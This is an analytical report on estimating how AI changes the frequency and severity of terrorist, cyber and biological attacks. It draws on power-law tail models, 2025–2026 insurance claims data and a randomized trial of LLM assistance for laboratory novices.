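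Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the 2001 attack on New York was. They removed it from a record of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and fitted several tail models to the rest. They then calculated the chance that at least one attack in those 40 years would kill 2,749 people or more. To allow for uncertainty about the parameters, they refitted each model to 10,000 random resamples of the record.

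| Tail model | Chance, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point refitted each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law from 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential from 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal from 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |

The stretched exponential and lognormal distributions eventually fall faster than any power law, but they can follow one closely over the range of the data. Statistical tests could not reject any of the models in favor of another. The chance that a single attack is this deadly is three times as high under the power law starting at 10 deaths as under the lognormal. Choosing between these two models, which fit about equally well, therefore changes the estimate for this threshold as much as tripling the number of attacks would, and the difference would be larger for still deadlier attacks.

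The estimate also depends on how the model treats small attacks. A single power law fitted to every deadly attack gives an 18% chance, while one fitted only to attacks with at least 10 deaths gives 32%. The first model underestimates the share of deadly attacks that kill 10 or more people, predicting 4% when the true share was 7.5%.

Clauset and Woodard repeated the analysis with the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly. The best-fitting exponent was 1.91, a much lighter tail than in the first database, but the estimated chance of an attack as deadly as September 11 was higher, at 53%. This is partly because many of the resamples gave an exponent near 1.4. The 90% interval for that chance ran from 12% to 85%, so a single best-fitting exponent summarizes that record poorly.

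Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied both the number of attacks and the tail model:

| Tail model | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The range of attack numbers is realistic, since deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed at least 10 people stayed near 8%, so this is close to a pure change in frequency. Clauset and colleagues had earlier concluded that severe attacks were about as frequent as before, but they counted an attack as severe only if it was above the point where the fitted power law starts. That point had moved upward, which can hide an increase in frequency.

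Forecasts of this kind assume that the future resembles the past. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives a counterexample. In 1864, a forecaster relying only on history would have expected no US president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three in that time.

Clauset and Woodard also modeled each type of weapon separately. Explosives had a 37% chance of producing an attack as deadly as September 11 over the 40 years, and chemical and biological weapons had a 2% chance. Chemical and biological attacks had a heavy tail but added little to the overall risk because they were rare. If AI made them more common, the overall tail would become heavier even if no type of attack became more harmful. In the running example, if AI added one attack every ten years from a category with an exponent of 0.5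 and the same $1 million minimum, attack frequency would rise by 5%, from 2 to 2.1 a year. Attacks of $100 million or more would become six times as frequent, rising from 0.002 to 0.012 a year. An analyst who pooled all the attacks would see the shape of the severity distribution change, even though the cause was extra attempts.

### Cyber losses and the dispute over the mean

Researchers agree that cyber losses have a heavy tail but disagree on how heavy it is. Chen and Wang cite two studies with exponents between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used a commercial database from Advisen with more than 132,000 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. It estimated an exponent below 0.5 for most types of event and concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean, which could make them uninsurable. But only 3,792 of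 the events, about 3%, had the loss and company data needed for the analysis.

*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2022), by an overlapping team, found that estimates from the same database depend heavily on the method. For finance and insurance companies, the usable methods gave exponents from 0.11 to 0.28. Several of these fits begin at the smallest loss on record, so small losses largely determine the result. In the information sector, one fit begins at $1 and gives an exponent of 0.09. That exponent implies that about 90 of the sector's 668 losses should have been $5 billion or more, but the largest was $5 billion.

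The figures for the biggest losses are also doubtful. Peters and colleagues point out that reported losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded and may never be paid in full. They tried leaving out the largest losses, but their estimates and the insurance premiums they calculated still varied with how many they removed.

French police records point to a lighter tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyzes 208,037 complaints made to the Gendarmerie between July 2015 and April 2019. About 61,000 of them gave a positive amount of damage, and above roughly €10,000 those amounts follow a power law with an exponent of 1.24 (range 1.21 to 1.26). The paper concludes that the mean is probably finite. But two other methods applied to the same losses gave exponents of 1.02 and 1.04, with ranges extending below 1.

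The two databases also cover different kinds of cases. Most French complaints came from individuals, usually about fraud, and the largest loss was €8 million. Advisen collects many of its cases from news reports and official disclosures, which are less likely to include a company's small losses. Neither exponent is a reliable estimate of the severity tail for attacks on many companies at once.

The newest estimate for events that each hit at least two organizations comes from *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026). Henderson, Solomko and colleagues used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. They fitted a power law to the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims from each year. The tail exponent was 0.74, so events ten times as large are 5.5 times as rare. A lognormal and a power law with a cutoff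 fitted slightly better, but not significantly. The events also include accidents, such as the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024.

The tail exponent for victims equals the exponent for money only if total loss is proportional to the number of victims. If total loss instead grows as the number of victims to the power 0.7, because victims of larger events lose less on average, the exponent of 0.74 for victims becomes 0.74/0.7, or 1.06, for money. That is above 1, so the mean loss is finite. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the link between victims and losses is loose. Of the four events in their data that cost about $1 billion or more, one ranked only seventh by number of victims.

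They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, which they take to be a $200 billion loss, would happen once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The 206 years is an average of waiting times across 10,000 fits, so the long waits from the lightest-tailed fits have the most weight. If events of MOVEit's size happen every 4.2 years, as they estimate, a tail exponent of 0.74 implies a wait of about 127 years for one 100 times larger.

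The trend in severity is even less certain than its level. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2022), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, combined three large databases and found that losses were shifting toward smaller sizes. A later version of the paper found that losses from malicious events had been shifting toward larger sizes since 2018. Shevchenko, Jang and Malavasi (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, found no distinct pattern linking the frequency of events, the size of losses and the number of records affected.

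### How long a change would take to show

Suppose an analyst knows that the baseline in the running example is two successful attacks a year, and AI triples that rate, to about six. A year with six or more attacks would be good evidence of a change, because it has only a 1.7% chance under the baseline. But the first year's count could still fall below six by chance, so a longer record would make the test more reliable.

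| Years of data | Expected at baseline | Number that counts as a warning | Chance of a false warning | Chance of a warning if frequency has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 55% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2.1% | 84% |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 2.0% | 95% |

In practice the analyst also has to estimate the baseline. If the estimate came from ten years with 20 attacks, the chance of a false warning in one year would be 2.6% instead of 1.7%. Clustering raises this chance more. If successful attacks always came in pairs, the chance of six or more in a year under the baseline would be 8%.

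A threefold scale change could show just as quickly. Only 19% of baseline attacks cost $3 million or more, so without a change, the chance of three such attacks in a row would be 0.7%. This comparison works only if the analyst has complete records of small losses and $1 million is the smallest possible loss.

A heavier tail takes far longer to detect. Peters and colleagues give the variance of a standard estimate of the tail exponent as the exponent squared divided by the number of losses, so

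standard error = a/√n

This matches the terrorism data, where 1.38/√547 gives the reported error of 0.06. To tell an exponent of 1.125 from the baseline of 1.5, the gap of 0.375 should be at least two standard errors:

2 × 1.5/√n = 0.375, so n = 64

At two attacks a year, 64 attacks would take 32 years to accumulate. Even then, the analyst would have only about an even chance of noticing the change, because half of all estimates would miss the detection threshold. An 84% chance, the same as for detecting a tripled frequency after two years, would require 121 attacks, or about 60 years, by which time the AI systems that caused the change would be long obsolete.

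Waiting for catastrophes is no faster, because even with the heavier tail, an attack causing $100 million or more in losses happens about once every 89 years. Collecting 121 losses above $10 million would take about 800 years.

The wait is shorter where attacks are common. Clauset and Woodard's record contains 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths over 40 years, or about 25 a year, so 121 attacks would take five years. Differences of this size do show up in such data, where the gap between the exponents for OECD and other countries is more than four times its standard error. Chemical and biological attacks happened about once every two years, so 121 of them would take more than two centuries.

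### When the records change instead of the attacks

These waiting times assume that the records cover attacks of every size equally well throughout. A change in reporting can look like any of the changes AI might cause. If victims reported a third of attacks before a new disclosure law and all of them afterward, the recorded frequency would triple even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The unreported share can be much larger than two thirds. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* cites an estimate that France had roughly 250 ransomware attacks for every complaint.

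The severity tail can look heavier than it is if larger attacks are more likely to be recorded. If the chance of recording an attack is proportional to its size raised to a power r, and the true tail exponent is a, the recorded exponent is a − r. With r = 0.375, a $10 million attack is 2.4 times as likely to be recorded as a $1 million one, and a true exponent of 1.5 appears as 1.125. If one in ten $1 million attacks were recorded, the chance of recording could keep rising at this rate up to $464 million, where every attack would be recorded.

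Changes in definition can have even larger effects. In the database that Clauset and colleagues used, the exponent stayed near 1 until 1998 and then rose to about 1.5, probably mainly because the database had mostly covered international attacks and then began to include many more domestic ones, which tend to be smaller. An analyst who didn't know this would think that terrorism's tail had become lighter, by more than the difference between 1.5 and 1.125. The same database counts the September 11 attacks as three events, one for each location.

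Mistakes in individual records matter most in the tail. When researchers checked the 1,100 largest losses in the French data by hand, most of the errors they found came from a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. They could correct these by reading the original complaints, but an analyst who has only the amounts can't.

Reporting delays hide increases in attack frequency. Recorded events in the Advisen data fall after 2016, and Malavasi and colleagues warn that late reporting may be part of the reason. Eling and colleagues corrected for such delays and found that cyber events were growing faster than the raw counts implied. The 2023 version of *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, by Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, found that malicious events had grown exponentially for two decades. Because this growth began before capable AI, a constant baseline is the wrong comparison. The most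 recent years, when attackers had the best AI, are also missing the most reports.

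## Incident and insurance data: what has moved so far

In 2025 and 2026, insurers received more claims for email fraud, and by autumn 2026 brokers and security firms were reporting more cyber incidents overall. Average losses fell at one large insurer and rose at others. Most of these figures come from companies that sell insurance or security services. Few include a count of failed attempts, so the figures are much better evidence about successful attacks than about attempts.

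Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* defines frequency as claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim. A claim usually follows a successful attack, so claims per policy is a reasonable proxy for attack frequency among insured companies. Counts of incidents and notifications are broader, because a client may report a problem that ends up costing nothing.

### More incidents in autumn 2026

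Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). If the incidents were independent, chance alone would almost never produce this gap, and the underlying rate in October was probably between 1.6 and 3.1 times the rate in May. If incidents came in groups of three, because one break-in at a supplier affected three clients, the range would widen to between 1.2 and 4 times. Comparing two other two-week periods might also have given a different ratio.

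Marsh compared the number of incidents, not their cost. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, told Reuters that "we could attribute AI to a significant number of these." This is her judgment, not a count of cases, and a broker gains when clients worry about attacks. Schnur also said companies were taking longer to contain attacks, which seems more likely to raise the cost of each attack than the number of attacks.

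Firms that help victims recover describe the same rise. Max Henderson of Kroll said that every month of 2026 had been busier than the one before, and attributed much of the increase to AI. Hinton (2026), in *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*, notes that Kroll has a commercial interest in that trend. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that a breach reported on October 29 convinced Guy Segal of Sygnia, an Israeli competitor, that the company had reached its limit. One firm's workload is a poor measure of the number of attacks, because a victim turned away by a full firm calls another, whose caseload grows without any additional attack. Still, a broker and two response firms all saw a rise, so it is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

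In 2025, notifications from Marsh's clients rose by 8% in the UK, to a record 668 (Marsh, *UK Cyber Claims 2025*), but fell across Europe as a whole (Rosanes, 2026, *Europe cyber incidents fall, but severity keeps insurers cautious*). In the US and Canada they fell by 29%. The broker attributed this partly to the lack of any 2025 equivalent of the CrowdStrike failure or the attack on Change Healthcare, a US medical payments company, each of which had affected many clients at once in 2024 (Marathe, 2026, *Marsh*). If those two events produced 40% of 2024's notifications, for example, then all other notifications rose by 18% in 2025 even though the total fell by 29%. Shared events therefore have to be removed from counts like these before they can show a trend in independent attacks.

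### Coalition's claims by type of attack

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Coalition, which sells cyber insurance and security products to more than 100,000 businesses in five countries. The table combines figures from the company's announcement of its 2025 results (Coalition, 2026) with claim rates from Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). In business email compromise, a criminal gets into a company's email inbox. In funds transfer fraud, a criminal gets money sent to the wrong account. The last column multiplies the claim rate by the average loss.

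| Type of claim | Claims per 100 policies | Change from 2024 | Average loss | Change from 2024 | Loss per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 0.47 | +15% | $27,000 | −28% | $130 |
| Funds transfer fraud | 0.42 | −18% | $141,000 | −14% | $590 |
| Ransomware | 0.32 | About 0% | $262,000 | −19% | $840 |
| All claims | 1.54 | +3% | $116,000 | −19% | $1,790 |

With 100,000 policies, a rate of 1.54% is about 1,540 claims a year. Chance alone often moves a count of that size by 3% or more, so the rise in total frequency is no evidence of a change. The rise in email compromise is about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

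Later figures strengthen the case for email compromise. Woods (2026) reported in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* that overall claims frequency was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025, but email compromise claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. A flat first half and a 30% rise in the second half would match the 15% rise for the whole year. Woods argued that AI contributes by automating work that criminals used to do by hand, such as writing messages and searching stolen inboxes.

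The 30% figure comes from Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026), which uses anonymized claims from more than 110,000 policyholders. Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry group's report, lists Woods as a contributor from Coalition. The article and the briefing are therefore one company's reading of one set of claims and should count as a single piece of evidence.

Woods's main example of AI-assisted email compromise is EvilTokens, a criminal service that appeared in February 2026. It might help explain why claims kept rising that year, but it can't have started the rise, which began in late 2025.

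Even a large increase in email compromise claims would add little to total losses. They made up 31% of Coalition's claims in 2025 but only 7% of its losses, so 30% more of them would raise the loss per policy by about 2%. About half of Coalition's transfer fraud claims also began with a compromised inbox, and these cost an average of $112,000. If these claims became 30% more frequent too, the loss per policy would rise by about 6% in total.

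### The fall in average loss may not last

Coalition's earlier figures give reason to doubt its view that the 19% fall in average loss is a sign that businesses were limiting the damage from attacks. Its *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) put the average loss for 2024 at $115,000. But for $116,000 in 2025 to be a 19% fall, the 2024 average must have been about $143,000, or 25% more than Coalition first reported.

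The most likely reason for the revision is that expensive claims take longer to settle. A company hit by ransomware may not know the full cost of lost business for months, and lawsuits take even longer. A change in Coalition's methods or customers could also explain the revision. If the 2025 average also grows by 25%, it will reach about $144,000, and the apparent fall in severity will disappear.

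The small claims from email compromise also pull down the overall average, as in the earlier example of cheaper attacks on smaller victims. But they account for only part of the fall, because average losses fell within all three types of attack in the table.

This delay makes severity harder to track than frequency. An insurer hears about a reported attack within weeks but learns its cost later, and the largest costs probably arrive last. If AI had made the worst attacks of 2026 more harmful, early averages for that year would be unlikely to show it.

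### Other insurers report rising losses

Travelers, a US insurer, reported a much larger rise in fraud. *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses* (Hemenway, 2026) quotes Christine Mapes of Travelers as saying financial fraud and email compromise make up about half of its cyber claims. The frequency of these claims rose 57% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. If other claims stayed the same, total cyber claims would have risen about 22%. Mapes also said severity had risen about 30% since 2023, an average of about 9% a year.

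The combined frequency of Coalition's two fraud categories fell about 3% during 2025. The difference from Travelers could mean that the increase came mostly in 2026, that the two insurers have different customers, or that they classify claims differently. The same theft can appear under email compromise at one insurer and under transfer fraud at another.

Chubb found that severity in the US had been stable for businesses with less than $100 million in revenue, had risen considerably for middle-sized companies, and had risen most for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Claims frequency had risen since 2022 among the smallest and largest businesses and stayed more stable for those in between. A heavier tail could produce this pattern in severity, since the largest companies have the most to lose, but Chubb attributed it to the rising cost of business interruption and of lawsuits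 over data and privacy.

The comparison with Europe supports that explanation. Chubb found lower severity there for companies of every size, and attributed most of the gap to a lack of expensive lawsuits. The same attack with the same AI tools can therefore cost more in one legal system than in another. A severity curve fitted to American claims would reflect litigation costs as well as attackers' capabilities.

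### From attempts to losses

Measures of attempts and losses can differ widely. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) cites a finding by the security company Huntress that phishing by the service rose 1,380% in early 2026 compared with the year before, to about 15 times its earlier level. Taken at face value, that rise and the 57% rise in fraud claims at Travelers would mean that success per attempt had fallen by almost 90%.

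The two numbers probably don't measure the same thing, because claims include fraud by every method and the phishing figure concerns one service. The phishing figure's baseline is also unclear, because EvilTokens launched in February 2026 and so had no attacks of its own a year earlier.

Microsoft, which led an operation against EvilTokens in September, linked the service to more than 12,000 hijacked email accounts in over 10,000 organizations (Colliander, 2026, *Nya AI-verktyget avslöjat*). This figure covers only successful hijackings, so calculating a success rate would also require the number of people who received a phishing message. A hijacked account is also only a step toward a theft. If every organization had lost $27,000, Coalition's average for email compromise, the total would have been $270 million, but many probably lost nothing.

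Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* that EvilTokens used AI throughout an attack. After an attacker got into an inbox, the service's chatbot worked out who trusted whom and who could approve payments. One service could therefore change several quantities at once. Subscriptions for $600 to $1,500 let people with few resources make attempts, and personalized messages could raise the success rate. Identifying who could approve payments could raise the loss from each success.

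In August 2026, Microsoft found a campaign in which attackers sent more than a million emails that showed signs of AI assistance, each asking a company to pay a false invoice of nearly $50,000 (Smalley, 2026, *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*). The number of successes is unknown, so the number of attempts is little guide to the harm. The attackers would have collected about $500,000 if one email in 100,000 had worked, or about $5 million if one in 10,000 had.

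AI developers can see some of what attackers do with their models, but usually not what victims lose. Rosanes (2026), in *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem*, reported that an Anthropic threat report documented falling attack costs. Lower costs are a reason to expect more attempts, but they don't show how many succeeded.

*US cybercrime losses hit $21bn as SMB coverage gap persists* (Rosanes, 2026) reports FBI data that put US cybercrime losses at $21 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Like any annual total, this figure doesn't separate the frequency of attacks from their severity.

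The FBI's totals also depend on what victims report. Email compromise cost more than seven times as much in 2025 as ransomware, data breaches and theft of intellectual property combined, according to Insurance Business' *Business email fraud drives bulk of US cybercrime losses* (2026). But in Coalition's claims, email compromise and transfer fraud together cost less than ransomware, probably because crime complaints mainly record stolen money, while insurers also pay for recovery and lost business. An analyst's choice of source could therefore determine whether AI-assisted fraud or ransomware looks like the main danger.

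### Deciding which losses are AI losses

The FBI linked $893 million, or about 4%, of the 2025 losses to AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, explains why such figures are probably too low. Allianz Commercial, an insurer of large companies, found that most insurers have no system for tracking claims involving AI and instead file them under cyber, directors' liability or product liability. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg." Allianz sells cover for such losses, so it gains if clients believe there are many more.

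Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. A well-written email could come from a language model or a careful criminal. If an AI agent found the weakness that let an attacker in, the victim's records may show only the break-in. A deepfake video call is easier to recognize afterward. Woods describes a $190,000 fraud in which an employee met a fake chief executive on Microsoft Teams.

Counting AI-assisted attacks would not measure uplift, even if every attack were labelled correctly. Suppose a criminal gang commits 100 frauds a year and begins to write all its messages with AI. If it still commits 100 frauds and steals the same amount, AI-assisted frauds rise from 0 to 100, but the uplift is zero. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported an 89% increase in attacks by adversaries who use AI, according to Hinton's article on Allianz. Part of that increase may come from existing attackers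 adopting AI.

Some insurers doubt that it makes sense to label AI-powered attacks separately. In an interview with Snape (2026), *You can’t really separate them*, the head of cyber at the insurer HSB argued for keeping such attacks within ordinary cyber cover. That may suit customers, who would not have to prove which tools an attacker used, but it leaves insurers with little reason to record AI's role.

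The broker Willis reached a similar view from a longer record. It analyzed 5,500 claims from 95 countries, covering January 2013 to January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). Willis' *Getting value from cyber insurance* concludes that AI was making existing threats such as ransomware and fraud worse, but was not yet a separate driver of claims. Most of those 13 years came before capable AI, and the record ends before the increases of 2026.

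### What else changed at the same time

Victims' decisions about paying ransoms directly affect severity, and the sources disagree about whether payment is becoming more common. Among Coalition's customers, a record 86% of businesses hit by ransomware refused to pay in 2025, although average demands rose by 47% to more than $1 million. S-RM, a security consultancy, found that the share of victims who paid rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). If the average payment stayed the same, that increase would raise ransom costs per victim by 71%, even if attackers' capabilities did not change.

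Attackers changed their methods too. Claims Journal's *Cyber Claims Data Shows ‘New Economics’ of Cybercrime* (2026) reported that demands to suppress stolen data grew from 49% of extortion claims at Resilience, another insurer, in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second. In these cases, criminals threaten to publish files instead of locking them. At Coalition, ransomware attacks that combined both tactics cost an average of $299,000, compared with $138,000 for attacks that only locked files. A shift in tactics can therefore change average severity even if AI plays no part. AI may also have contributed to the shift by making large collections of stolen files easier to search.

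Better defenses can hide an uplift. Stable claims frequency from 2022 through 2025 could mean that AI made no difference, or that attackers doubled their attempts while defenders halved the success rate. Coalition and Chubb credit their customers' security for some of the good results, but both have an interest in doing so because they sell or arrange security services. A count of blocked attacks would help distinguish these explanations, but insurers never hear about most failed attempts.

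The mix of insured companies also changes. At Coalition, businesses with more than $100 million in revenue had 5.72 claims per 100 policies and an average loss of $268,000. Those with less than $25 million had 1.21 claims and an average loss of $77,000. If an insurer had only these two groups, and the larger businesses went from 5% to 10% of its customers, its claims frequency would rise by 16% and its average loss by 24%, even though each company's risk stayed the same. Publishing rates separately for each size of company, as Coalition and Chubb do, removes much of this problem. The rates still leave out companies without insurance, which may have weaker defenses.

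Insurance claims can understate the largest losses because a policy pays only up to its limit, and Chubb noted that the limits in use had decreased since 2021. One company's claim can also exclude much of the damage to others. After the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, the company reported a pre-tax loss of £485 million, but Chubb cites an estimate of £1.9 billion for the whole UK economy, with more than 5,000 organizations affected.

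### How insurers have adjusted for AI

Published accounts of how insurers are adjusting for AI have so far mostly concerned how to classify losses, not how much to change estimates of frequency or severity. Allianz is building a system that records claims by cause. One of its categories, "AI-accelerated loss," covers cases in which AI increases the scale of fraud or cyberattacks, which could mean more attacks or larger ones. CyberCube, which sells catastrophe models to insurers, has matched types of AI event to types of insurance policy but leaves each insurer to fill in the details.

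Ordinary insurance pricing already responds to AI after a delay. Chubb says recent trends in frequency and severity help set the next year's premiums, so an insurer that sees more fraud claims will eventually charge more without estimating AI's contribution. Chubb's *Risk Management* describes AI as a multiplier across existing risks, not a source of new kinds of claim. Recamara (2026) reports in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* that Moody's, which sells risk models and credit ratings, likewise found that AI had so far amplified existing methods of attack. This supports changing the numbers in existing models before adding new kinds of event. But Moody's also found that attacks that once took weeks now take hours, which could leave less time to contain the largest ones.

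Market prices are a poor guide to what insurers believe. Cyber insurance rates were still falling in late 2026, but this may reflect competition for customers more than confidence about AI. GlobalData, a research company, expected total premiums to grow by 6.9% in 2026 and 10% in 2027 as businesses responded to more frequent attacks. Total premiums can grow while individual policies get cheaper if enough new customers buy coverage.

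Applying the 57% increase at Travelers to both fraud categories in Coalition's 2025 losses would raise the expected loss by about $410 per policy, or 23%. Multiplying every loss by 1.23 would raise it by the same amount. More fraud claims of the usual size would hardly affect the chance of a $100 million loss, but multiplying every loss by 1.23 would make one 36% more likely if the tail exponent were 1.5, as in the running example. A reinsurer that pays only for very large losses would therefore charge about the same if fraud claims became more frequent, but more if every loss grew.

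### More claims, or one enormous loss

Coalition expects AI to affect cyber risk mainly by making attacks more frequent. Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*, reported the company's warning that claims and premiums could rise as email compromise and financial fraud become more common. Experts interviewed by Snape (2026), in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*, made a similar prediction about attacks by AI agents. The 2026 claims from Travelers and Coalition are the best evidence for this view, and they fit the economic argument that cheaper attempts make smaller victims worth attacking.

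Richard Ford, CyberCube's vice president of engineering, takes the opposite position in the title of *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one* (Ford, 2026). Accumulation is the insurance term for many policies paying out because of one event. Michael Bruch of Allianz warned that many companies now depend on the same AI models and data centers, so a fault in one could cause losses worldwide. Such losses would break the assumption that attacks arrive independently.

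Coalition and CyberCube each have a business reason to emphasize the kind of loss they know best, though that doesn't make either of them wrong. Coalition mostly receives claims for common attacks and also sells tools to prevent them, while CyberCube sells models of rare catastrophes.

The evidence that AI has increased very large losses is weaker so far. Allianz found that ransomware still caused about 60% of large cyber claims by value, and that overall severity had fallen somewhat. Chubb presents the Jaguar Land Rover attack as a lesson about supply chains, not AI. The attack shows that one incident can harm thousands of organizations, but it isn't evidence that AI has made such attacks more likely.

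Both views could be right, because they concern different parts of the curve. Suppose AI added to the running example one event every 200 years that cost $500 million. Successful attacks would rise from 2 a year to 2.005, and the expected annual loss would rise by 42%, from $6 million to $8.5 million. Losses of $100 million or more would become 3.5 times as frequent. Yet there would be a 99% chance that the 2025 and 2026 claims contained no such event and so looked the same as they would without the added risk. Detecting a heavier tail from claims alone could take decades, as the earlier calculation showed.

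## Controlled trials and the forecasts built on them

A randomized trial can isolate the effect of AI, whereas insurance claims reflect everything that changed in a year. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give everyone the same tasks, and compare the results. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between their results is strong evidence that AI caused it.

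Trials mostly measure the success rate of people who are already attempting an attack, which is one input to the formula for attacks per year. Participants have agreed to take part, so a trial can't show how many new attackers AI would attract. Some trials also time the work, which helps estimate how many attempts one attacker could make. Severity is the hardest input to test, because nobody can let a real attack run its course.

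### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of AI help with physical laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone and without instructions on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They could try each task as often as they liked.

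The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four participants with AI and five without it completed all three.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
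| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. But leaving out people who dropped out weakens the protection random assignment gives, and testing several outcomes makes it more likely that one difference will be significant by chance.

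The interval for the core tasks is wide enough to include both a large decrease and a large increase. If it described the success rate in the running example, the baseline of 2 successful attacks a year could fall to 0.5 or rise to 5.2. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting one to about 17%. A new trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

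After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it applies to a single task, and an attacker would have to complete many.

The gains at separate tasks probably wouldn't compound fully, because success at one wasn't independent of success at another. Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production. If success had been independent apart from that rule, about four people across both groups would have completed all three core tasks. Nine did, probably because some people were better at laboratory work in general.

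AI did seem to speed up some of the work. Participants who had it succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average and needed a median of three tries instead of four. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into a higher success rate, but the trial ended too soon to show whether they would.

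### Poor advice or unskilled hands

Two explanations for the small effect lead to different predictions about newer AI. Improving the written advice would help novices only a little if they failed because they lacked manual skill and judgment, but better models could help them a lot if they failed because the advice was wrong.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation in participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. Part of the cloning task was a planning problem that people could solve on a computer before starting lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having solved it, but only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Many had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the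 task, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The lower rate had made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

If all 60 people who began this work had planned it correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 participants (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% in the internet group. A model that fixed only the planning errors could therefore raise the ratio from 0.85 to about 1.8. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

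Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models handle poorly worded questions better and no longer make several of the mistakes the team found. The trial's result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of current models.

The trial made some things easier than they would be in a real attack and others harder. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It also used AI models without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. In a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. The author also wrote that the trial directly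 tested only one threat, a novice learning laboratory work, and that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

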